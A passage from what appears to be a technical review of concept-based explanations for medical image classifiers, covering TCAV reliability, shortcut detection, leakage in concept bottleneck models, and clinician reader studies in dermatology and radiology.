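Yan and colleagues' dataset was not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case. They fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard image network, to detect melanoma in the ISIC 2019 images, reaching an AUC of 0.91 on validation data. They took the twelve medical concepts from derm7pt and labelled three possible confounders by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. For each concept they used 70 images and 30 random seeds, giving 30 CAVs per layer. They also computed TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues had not done, so the experiment tests the usual way of interpreting CAVs and doesn't replicate the earlier study.

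With random images as negative examples, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to images that the experts had labelled "absent" for the structure in question, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. Accuracy for the confounders was 80–90%, probably because a ruler is much easier to recognise than an irregular streak.

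Irregular and atypical structures had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers. The scores for the confounders were often not significant. A researcher with only these scores would probably have reported that the model relies on the features dermatologists use and ignores artifacts.

The pattern of medical scores was also much the same for both sets of negatives, even though some classifiers trained with random negatives could hardly detect their concept. If a vector that barely detects irregular streaks still gets a medically sensible score, such a score is weak evidence that the vector represents irregular streaks.

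The similarities between vectors were worse. With "absent" images as negatives, the vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. A similarity of 0.11 is low, but the similarity between opposites should have been among the lowest for that concept, and it was the highest. The vector for "irregular" is therefore probably not measuring irregularity alone.

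Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores. The vectors trained with random negatives were too inaccurate, and those trained with "absent" negatives did not represent the concepts they were labelled with. The network may well use the dermatologists' criteria, but these scores can't show whether it does.

### How negative examples change what a vector means

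Nicolson and colleagues suspect that opposite concepts came out similar because they shared the same negatives. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for how much vascular structure is visible and one for how irregular it is. Typical images would be at these points:

| Label | Amount visible | Irregularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | 0 | 0 |
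| Regular | 1 | −0.9 |
| Irregular | 1 | 0.9 |

A linear classifier's vector points roughly from the average negative to the average positive. With "absent" images as negatives, the vector for "regular" is (1, −0.9) and the vector for "irregular" is (1, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is

(1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.81) = 0.19 / 1.81 ≈ 0.10

The similarity is positive because both vectors partly represent "vascular structures are visible". If the negatives are instead a random mixture with equal numbers of all three kinds, their average is (0.67, 0), the vectors become (0.33, −0.9) and (0.33, 0.9), and the similarity falls to about −0.76. In the real experiment, the similarity between opposites also disappeared when the negatives were random. This supports the explanation, as does earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues on how the choice of example images alters explanations. Nicolson and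 colleagues still present the explanation as a hypothesis.

The effect on TCAV can be serious. Suppose the melanoma score rises when any vascular structure is visible, and irregularity has no effect on it. The gradient is then (1, 0), and its product with the "irregular" vector is positive for every image, so "irregular vascular structures" gets a TCAV score of 1, which a dermatologist would approve of. Using random negatives doesn't solve this, because the product gets smaller but stays positive, and TCAV counts only the sign. Comparing irregular images directly with regular ones gives the right result in this example, because the vector is then (0, 1) and the product is zero.

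Random negatives have another drawback when a concept is common. Of the 823 moles and melanomas that Lucieri and colleagues used from derm7pt, 390 had irregular dots or globules. If random images contain them as often, 47% of the "negatives" are mislabeled positives. A perfect detector would then score only about 76%, so this mislabeling may explain some of the poor accuracy with random negatives. The usual advice to use random images comes from concepts such as stripes, which most photographs don't contain.

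Correlations in the example images can also make a harmless artifact look important. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin lesion network on images without a drawn-in microscope lens. They then examined it using sets of images in which they had added the lens mainly to melanomas, with correlations between the two from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned the lens as a shortcut, but the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens still rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across 18 concepts and classes. The scores from two kinds of CAV also stayed high.

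Their own method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the lens. ICON assigns shared variation to whichever variable contributes most, so it might also have missed real shortcuts. However, its score for the lens rose to 43% in networks trained with the artifact.

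### Rulers and dark corners

The confounder vectors in the melanoma re-analysis were more trustworthy than the medical ones. They were accurate, and in the earlier layers the vector for dark corners concentrated on the corners of the image. But the vector for dark borders concentrated on the top edge. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the example images had too many borders at the top, so they flipped the images at random and refitted the vectors. Accuracy improved and more of the TCAV scores became significant, although the vector for dark borders was still stronger on one side.

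The results were still inconclusive. The scores suggested that the model was sensitive to dark corners, but they varied so much between runs that Nicolson and colleagues called the evidence weak. For rulers, the scores indicated a positive influence on the melanoma output at one layer and a negative influence at a later layer. The classifiers at these two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one result over the other. An analyst who tested only one of these layers would have reported a clear finding.

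Pasting a ruler into photographs of harmless lesions and recording the change in the output would be an easy test of whether this model uses rulers. The same test would work for dark corners, which are even easier to add.

### Classifiers with a known answer

Editing medical signs in an image requires a generative model. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained one that draws lesions with an adjustable amount of each of the seven checklist structures. They compared it with TCAV on control classifiers that had each learned to detect a single structure, such as vascular structures, from pairs of images that differed in that structure but were closely matched on the other six. A sound method should therefore rank that structure as the most important.

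The researchers' version of TCAV identified the right structure for 11 of 16 control classifiers, and the version in a widely used software package did so for none of the three it was tried on. Increasing each structure in the generated images and observing the classifier's output identified the right one for all 16. TCAV was also unstable. When two classifiers differed only in random seed, their TCAV rankings had a mean correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.88 for rankings from the generated images.

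The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. Rahman and colleagues applied it near the end of the network, and in two of the three architectures only averaging and a linear function came after that layer. In those two, the gradient at that layer is the same for every image, so the concept's estimated effect has the same sign for every image and each TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues avoided such layers for this reason.

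TCAV probably passed one of the tests for the wrong reason. Rahman and colleagues first built a control for the blue-whitish veil without matching the images. The veil is so rare that the two groups of training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The classifier probably learned vascular structures instead, as the generated images indicated. TCAV still returned "veil" because its concept examples came from the same labels and had the same imbalance.

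Rahman and colleagues also tested real melanoma classifiers. Increasing the pigmentation in generated images raised the melanoma output of all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on another collection. The effect was about four times as large as in classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, which serve as a baseline for how much any image model reacts to such a change.

The test does not isolate pigmentation, because the same adjustment also changed other structures. According to a separate concept model, the adjustment increased the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2. A follow-up analysis attributed just 3–18% of the effect to the veil, but most of the variation in the output remained unexplained. The images were only 128 by 128 pixels, and no dermatologist assessed them. Still, the test is better evidence than a gradient alone that melanoma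 classifiers respond to pigmentation.

### Shortcuts in large multimodal models

Yan and colleagues found their artifacts by clustering saliency maps, but the other studies began with a short list of concepts, so they could find only what the researchers had thought to look for. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20,000 concepts at once on OpenFlamingo, a family of small open models that take images and text and reply in text.

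Their method, visual concept ranking, replaces hand-picked examples with automatic labels. A separate model that matches pictures to words scores how well each image fits each word in a list of common English words and dermatological terms. For each word, a linear regression then finds the direction v in OpenFlamingo's activations that best predicts those scores. The importance of the concept is the average sensitivity over all N images:

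ψ = (1/N) Σ gradient · v

The gradient is of the log-probability that the model completes the sentence with "malignant". Unlike a TCAV score, ψ reflects the size of each sensitivity as well as its sign. Janizek and colleagues repeated the procedure on resampled images and kept only concepts that passed a significance threshold adjusted for the number of words tested.

On artificial images with known answers, ψ correlated at 0.53 with the measured effect of changing a feature. It failed for positional features such as left and right. In a harder test, a feature that counted against the label in training was positively correlated with it in the images used for the explanation. The method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates features with outputs.

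On photographs of skin lesions, two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin). Both names were wrong, as the images that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. Ink is a confounder because doctors mark the lesions they already find suspicious. In another version of the model, concepts such as "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant", apparently because they stood for photographs of the face and scalp.

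Janizek and colleagues then confirmed all three shortcuts by changing the images. For the ink, they added four purple dots to generated pictures of skin. As expected from the ranking, the ink mattered on dark skin whether or not the prompt included example diagnoses, but on light skin only without them. Pictures of faces and scalps also received lower probabilities of malignancy than pictures of plain skin.

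These experiments show that the model reacts to the shortcuts, but not how often the shortcuts change a diagnosis. Janizek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of "identical lesions" on different backgrounds, but the generated pictures contained no lesions, and a real melanoma might outweigh the background. The experiments also did not test dots of another colour, so the model may be reacting to any dark spots. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of a different network, tested on real lesions, in which surgical ink reduced the share of harmless lesions correctly identified from 84.1% to 45.8%.

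When applied to chest X-rays, the same method ranked "wiring" among the top concepts for an abnormal scan. The best-matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already considered the patient ill. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, but they report no experiment that adds or removes the wires.

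## Knee and chest X-rays: models that predict through named concepts

In the skin lesion studies, researchers mostly searched for concepts inside networks that had learned only to diagnose. A concept bottleneck model makes that search unnecessary because it predicts the concepts first, then uses them to make its diagnosis. Koh and colleagues tested this design on knee X-rays, for which radiologists had already graded the signs of arthritis. Later studies found that the concept outputs of such models can contain a lot of information that their names don't describe.

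### The knee study

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-ray observations of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The model had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 4. They merged the two lowest grades, so their scale ran from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were radiologists' gradings of joint space narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) at different places in the knee. The researchers dropped eight other signs, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays didn't show them.

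The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 of a grade with joint or sequential training and 0.435 with independent training, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. It also predicted the concepts better than linear models fitted afterwards to the ordinary network's activations, with an error of 0.53 standard deviations against 0.68. These figures come from a small image network in 2020, so they are useful for comparing designs but not for judging what AI can do with an X-ray today.

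Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with those a radiologist had recorded for the same X-ray. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, probably because its second part had learned from true concept values.

The data favoured a good result on this test. Radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade, so each correction supplies part of the grade's definition. The Initiative recorded joint space narrowing for everyone, but the other signs only for people with at least one knee that reached grade 2 at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in assuming zeros for the rest. Some of the "correct" values therefore depend on the grade itself, and inserting them may reveal it. Most of the recorded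 values also came from a single reader. Koh and colleagues see hints in their results that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but say human studies would be needed to show this.

A newer system, *Knee-xRAI* (2026), depends heavily on evidence about the joint space. When its developers withheld that evidence, the share of grade 4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees from 76% to 19%. Its bone spur readings were poor, with agreement with manual labels averaging 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one site, agreement fell from 0.67 on validation data to 0.10 on test data. A radiologist would have many of these readings to correct, but the corrections would also be judgements. *ClinNet* (2026) notes that readers disagree about the grade with one another and with their own earlier readings, especially in early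 disease.

### What the bottleneck guarantees

The second part of a bottleneck model receives only the concept values. If a user changes the value for "joint space narrowing" and the predicted grade changes, the model uses that value to compute the grade. This is a stronger guarantee than a TCAV score offers, but the value may not accurately measure joint space narrowing.

Take two knees that both have a bone spur. The model gives the first a bone spur probability of 0.55 and the second 0.95. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, both count as "bone spur present". Suppose the true grades are 1 and 3, and the second part of the model has learned the rule

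grade = 5p − 1.75

where p is the bone spur probability. The predictions are 2.75 − 1.75 = 1 for the first knee and 4.75 − 1.75 = 3 for the second. Both are exactly right, but "bone spur present" can't explain why they differ, because it is true of both. The gap of 0.40 between the probabilities encodes the grade.

Now a radiologist confirms both spurs and sets both values to 1. The model then predicts a grade of 3.25 for both knees. The first prediction was right before the correction and is now off by more than two grades, although the radiologist made no mistake.

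Some of the gap could be innocent, since a faint spur deserves a lower probability than an obvious one. What matters for the explanation is whether the predicted concept is more informative about the answer than the true concept is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is the true one, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. In the example, C is the same for both knees, so it gives no information about which grade each has, but you can work out each grade exactly from Ĉ.

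For the same reason, deleting concepts from a bottleneck model and seeing the diagnosis get worse also proves little. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) presents such a deletion as a test of faithfulness. Setting nearly all the active concepts to zero reduced the AUC for ultrasound diagnosis from 86.67% to 70.21%. But a diagnosis computed from concept values will almost certainly get worse when most of those values are removed, whether or not the concepts are named correctly.

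### Leakage in practice

If the concept layer is a real bottleneck, a model with only one concept shouldn't do much better than the true value of that concept allows. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the same knee data by training a separate model for each of the ten concepts. The table gives the errors in predicting the grade:

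| How the grade was predicted | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten. Using only one of the concepts, it predicted the grade with an error of 0.44, whereas predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave an error of 0.80. The output named after that single sign evidently carried most of the model's information about the grade.

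Margeloiu and colleagues considered the other two kinds of training safe from this leakage because neither uses the grade to train the concept predictor. But the sequential model did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests a small leak there too.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger leak with sequential training. The first network estimated the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network used those two numbers to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were always "no" and could support only a guess. The second network was still right 69% of the time, because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and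 different digits lie at different distances.

They also tested what happens when a concept is missing, which is the normal situation in medicine. In their artificial data, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated yes-or-no concepts were true. A jointly trained model with outputs for only two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of those two allow at most 0.875. Each of the two outputs also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

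Leakage undermines corrections because overwriting a concept's value also deletes any extra information encoded in it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez measured this in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), using bird photographs and hospital records, where the task was to compute an early warning score from vital signs. One jointly trained bird model identified the species 82.1% of the time but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of birds. On both datasets, the sequential and joint models got worse as the researchers corrected more concepts, and still made mistakes when every concept was correct.

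By contrast, Koh and colleagues had found that corrections improved their main joint model. The weight given to concept errors during training probably explains part of the difference. When they reduced that weight from 1 to 0.01, corrections made the knee model slightly worse too. A developer who lets doctors correct concepts therefore has to test whether corrections improve that particular model.

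### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

A model can predict a concept accurately while relying on the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of an image each concept prediction depended on by blacking out parts of it. In photographs of birds, covering the body part that a concept refers to changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a completely covered tail, apparently from the head and body.

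Bird data make this especially likely. To reduce noise in the labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, and later studies often reuse their set-up. A network that recognises a crow can then give the right tail colour without looking at the tail. The contrast was clearer in photographs of everyday scenes (0.144 for the relevant object and 0.095 for others), and it was large in artificial images where the shapes in different positions were independent (0.500 and 0.052). Even on the artificial images, Raman and colleagues could completely change a concept prediction by altering only the irrelevant part. However, they used an optimisation method to search for the most damaging alteration, which is unlikely to appear in a hospital scan.

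Raman and colleagues didn't test medical images, but signs of arthritis tend to occur together, so a "bone spur" output could partly measure the joint space and still be accurate on ordinary test data. An easy check would be to cover the edge of the bone where the spur grows and see whether the output falls. Margeloiu and colleagues instead used saliency maps on bird images, and the maps for "leg colour" didn't highlight the leg. They add that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models, so this is weaker evidence than the covered-tail test.

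### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But yes-or-no concepts can also lower accuracy on real tasks. In the bird experiment of Havasi and colleagues, a model using them identified species with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best leaky model. Yes-or-no concepts can still leak, too, as Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless ones can together reveal a lot about an image.

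Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by predicting concepts one after another, so that each prediction could take the earlier ones into account. This raised species accuracy to 81.7%, and the share of birds for which every concept was predicted correctly rose from 68.0% to 81.4%. But the method slowed training on the hospital records, where one pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

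When important concepts are missing, they add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. Corrections to the named concepts still worked well with it. The side channel also makes it possible to estimate how complete the named concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This score is the information that the concepts c provide about the answer y, divided by the information that c and the input x provide together. A score of 1 means that the named concepts are enough. If the score is below 1, the user can either switch off the side channel and lose accuracy, or leave it on and accept that part of the diagnosis has no explanation. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that removing such side channels can make a model substantially less accurate. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the side channel, but the listed concepts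 can't count as the full reason for a diagnosis while it is on.

Other designs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that the extra capacity tends to increase leakage. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one such design leaked more than the standard model in a single run, scoring 0.098 against 0.052. A different model scored only 0.002, but this was because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Researchers who report leakage scores therefore also need to check that the model uses its concepts. Leakage scores can also depend on how researchers estimate them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measure was.

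Attempts to fix the locality problem have been less successful. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered images did not solve it without reducing accuracy. More varied training data helped with natural variation between images, because each concept appeared in more combinations with others. For knee X-rays, that means finding enough knees with spurs but a normal joint space.

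### Chest X-rays with concepts from reports and language models

Few hospitals have radiologists grade every sign on every X-ray, but most X-rays come with a written report. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) describes a system in which a radiologist lists key phrases for each concept. A program then marks a concept as present if one of its phrases appears in the report without a negation. This avoids grading each X-ray by hand, but a visible sign that the reporting radiologist did not think worth mentioning is marked as absent.

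Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used such labels for 40,083 X-rays, with 11 concepts and six possible findings. Their model, XpertCausal, reverses the usual direction and starts from the diseases that produce each sign. The probability of a sign is

P(sign) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π(1 − η)

where λ covers unexplained causes, and the product runs over the diseases present, each with a strength η. With λ = 0.05 and two diseases of strength 0.3, the probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.53. The model then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the predicted signs to the diseases. A radiologist decided in advance which diseases could produce which signs.

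XpertCausal's average AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that learned all the links from data and 0.683 for an ordinary network. The version without the radiologist's restrictions learned that a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) makes an X-ray "unremarkable", with a strength of 0.46. A clinician could spot this error at once because the concepts are named.

Rafferty and colleagues also report "graph faithfulness", meaning that XpertCausal's links agree with the radiologist's table. This agreement is evidence that the links are plausible, but the design partly ensures it, because the model can't learn a link that the table rules out. The model's concept predictions were only moderately accurate, with AUCs from 0.72 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) to 0.91 for "unremarkable". The reference labels for the signs and the diseases came from the same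 reports, and a single radiologist defined the concepts. The researchers leave tests on other hospitals' data and a formal evaluation by radiologists to future work.

Language models can supply the concepts as well as the labels. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 generated 150 questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", from passages in PubMed, a database of medical articles. A second language model answered each question from the written reports, and the answers were used to train a classifier for each concept. A final linear layer made the diagnosis. Its training penalized weights whose sign contradicted medical knowledge as given by a language model.

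Yang and colleagues built training sets with a deliberate confounder. For example, all the positive X-rays came from one hospital's dataset and all the negative ones from another's, and the test set reversed the pattern. They did the same for sex, age, race and the patient's position. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50 on the first two columns:

| Model | Same pattern as in training | Pattern reversed | Ordinary datasets |
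| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned image network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 |
| Network fine-tuned on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| Same concepts plus an unrestricted path | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 |

The bottleneck model was far more robust than the fine-tuned network. But a network trained on the same concept data without a bottleneck (second row) achieved most of the same gain. The bottleneck may have mainly helped by preserving accuracy on ordinary datasets. Most of the robustness disappeared when the model had an unrestricted path around the bottleneck (last row).

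A score of 58.8% is also not much better than guessing. With age as the confounder, the bottleneck scored 38.8%, so it was still using something related to age. The concepts themselves may vary with age, as an enlarged heart might, or the concept classifiers may leak information about age, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

It also does not show that the concepts are correct. Two medical students rated 30 of the PubMed concepts for X-rays, giving them an average of 3.70 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.77 for how verifiable they were from the image. The students judged only the questions and did not check the model's answers for particular patients.

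### Checking concepts and corrections on new data

In some recent studies, experts check the models' concept predictions. In *RadPRISM* (2026), radiologists rated a chest X-ray model's predictions on 100 cases from the original source and 100 from an external one. This is closer to what a hospital would need to know, but only one radiologist read each case, so the study can't measure disagreement between readers. The radiologists also saw the model's predictions and a map of the image regions it relied on before rating them, which may have made them more likely to agree. Having them grade the X-rays first, without the model's output, would avoid this.

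Concept errors are likely to become more common on unfamiliar data. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) attributes the failures of medical bottleneck models on such images to informative concepts that activate too weakly and confusing ones that activate when they shouldn't. It proposes amplifying the informative concepts and masking the confusing ones. In principle, a doctor could correct both kinds of error by hand. But if a concept's value also carries leaked information, that information may be wrong on unfamiliar images too. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) addresses this problem.

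*Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports that correcting concepts can help an ovarian ultrasound model on data unlike its training set. The researchers trained a bottleneck model on 361 samples from the Mayo Clinic and refined it using corrected concepts. Accuracy improved marginally on 164 test samples similar to the training data and noticeably on 644 samples from a different distribution. For chest X-rays, they compared the model's concept predictions with radiologists' original reports. This tests whether the model agrees with the reports, but not whether a radiologist's corrections would improve its diagnoses.

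## What doctors do with concept explanations

A concept explanation can be useful without being faithful. If an explanation draws a dermatologist's attention to grey patterns in a lesion, they may recognise a melanoma they would otherwise have missed, even if the classifier reached its diagnosis in some other way. A completely accurate explanation may still not change any of the dermatologist's diagnoses.

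To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare the same AI with and without the explanation, because the AI's diagnosis often helps by itself.

### The melanoma reader study

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, made this comparison with 116 clinicians, almost all dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Their classifier looks for named characteristics in a dermoscopic image, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics, and a mole otherwise.

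The named outputs therefore determine the diagnosis, as in a bottleneck model, but it is less certain that they measure the characteristics they are named after. The 14 dermatologists who labelled the images knew each diagnosis and had to choose characteristics that explained it, so the labels may partly record the diagnosis itself. Chanda and colleagues tested faithfulness by scrambling the pixels that a heat map marked as important and measuring the change in the output, but this tests the heat map and not whether the names are accurate.

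Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images (one of them a repeat) in three phases, at least two weeks apart. In the first phase they worked without AI. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw the characteristics it was based on, described in words and outlined on the image. Nobody told them that the lesions were the same each time.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
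| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that the clinician diagnosed correctly. The AI's diagnosis raised it by about six percentage points (P < 0.0001). The explanation added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

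The clinicians also rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the AI's, both from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation increased confidence by 12.25% (95% interval 9.06% to 15.74%) and trust by 17.52% (13.74% to 21.6%). But judging by the average ratings elsewhere in the article, each rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3–4%, with confidence going from roughly 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from 6.7 to 7.0. The reported percentages are probably higher because they average the percentage change for each image, so a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

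Trust in melanoma diagnoses was slightly higher when the AI listed the characteristics that the clinician had picked in the first phase (correlation 0.23), as we'd expect if doctors judge an explanation by its plausibility. For moles the correlation was −0.1, because many participants disagreed with the AI's most common explanation, "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. The AI gave this explanation often because one of the labelling dermatologists had chosen the term for most of the moles. Doctors found it unconvincing even though it correctly reported what the classifier had predicted.

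### The eye-tracking study

A year later the same group did find a significant gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. They first saw the AI's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, the diagnosis with its explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). The gain was 3.2 points for the 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam (P = 0.018) and 2.3 points for the 25 tracked by the dedicated device (P = 0.31).

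The eye-tracking result changes the earlier finding less than a comparison of P-values suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the explanation, calculated from the P-values, is roughly −1 to 3 points in the 2024 study and 0.6 to 5 points in the eye-tracking study. Both are compatible with a gain of one or two points. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the larger effect, including a more accurate classifier and a simpler task in which doctors no longer rated their confidence and trust, but they didn't test these separately.

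In both studies the explanation always came last, so doctors who saw it were also looking at the lesion again. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors rarely remember medical images, but that research was on radiology and doesn't rule out improvement with practice. Showing half of the doctors the explanation first would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing the lesion again.

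In both studies the classifier was more accurate than the doctors using it, so doctors could also have improved by deferring to it more often, without judging its evidence any better. In the 2024 study, a clinician who copied every answer from the AI would have scored about 81%, while clinicians given explanations averaged 73.2%.

There is better evidence that the newer classifier's explanations are useful, but less reason to think they are faithful. Chanda and colleagues gave the classifier a separate output for the diagnosis so that they could train it on images without labelled characteristics. The characteristics on the screen therefore no longer determine the diagnosis, and the classifier may diagnose melanoma for reasons that none of them covers.

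The eye movements themselves are weak evidence of how doctors use explanations. Dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both with explanations (22.7 against 16.7 on average) and without them (19.6 against 14.2).

### Other specialties

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-seven used heat maps or similar methods that score parts of the input, and only six used concepts. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

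In the largest concept study in the review, 46 clinicians in six hospitals judged explanations of obstetric ultrasound scans to be useful in about three quarters of cases. The explanations were based on anatomical landmarks and image quality. Another study, *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), found that five gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heat maps for clinical relevance. Both studies measured clinicians' opinions of the explanations, which may be a poor guide to whether they diagnose better.

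Ud Din and colleagues report that seven radiologists scored lesions on prostate MRI scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations, but do not give the size of the improvement. They contrast this with two studies of the same task, each with ten readers, in which heat maps and similar explanations did not improve accuracy. They conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That may be right, but the studies also differed in design, and seven readers are too few to settle the question.

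*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports on ten radiologists who staged lung cancers with a simulated AI. They were more willing to adopt the system when it gave concept explanations than when it gave no explanation (P < 0.05), but the other two kinds of explanation in the study also made them more willing. Because the AI was simulated, there may have been no real model for the explanations to represent faithfully.

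In studies that measured performance, most of the improvement tended to come from the AI's predictions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that ten clinicians estimating fetal age from ultrasound had an average error of 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with a model's predictions. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, not a significant change (P = 0.6). In a heat-map study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI and 88.5% with the AI and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was also not significant.

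### When the AI is wrong

Explanations are supposed to help doctors catch an AI's mistakes, but a persuasive explanation can also lead them to trust bad advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox".

In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations did not help clinicians notice the AI's errors. There were only two possible diagnoses, so clinicians who agreed with a wrong AI were also wrong. On the lesions the AI misdiagnosed, clinicians were right 37% of the time when they saw its diagnosis alone and 32% when they also saw the explanation. Errors were 4.8 percentage points more common with the explanation (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9), which is consistent with no effect or a sizeable increase in errors, but hardly with a useful reduction. We also can't tell how much of the agreement came from deference to the AI, since lesions that a classifier misdiagnoses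 are probably difficult for people as well.

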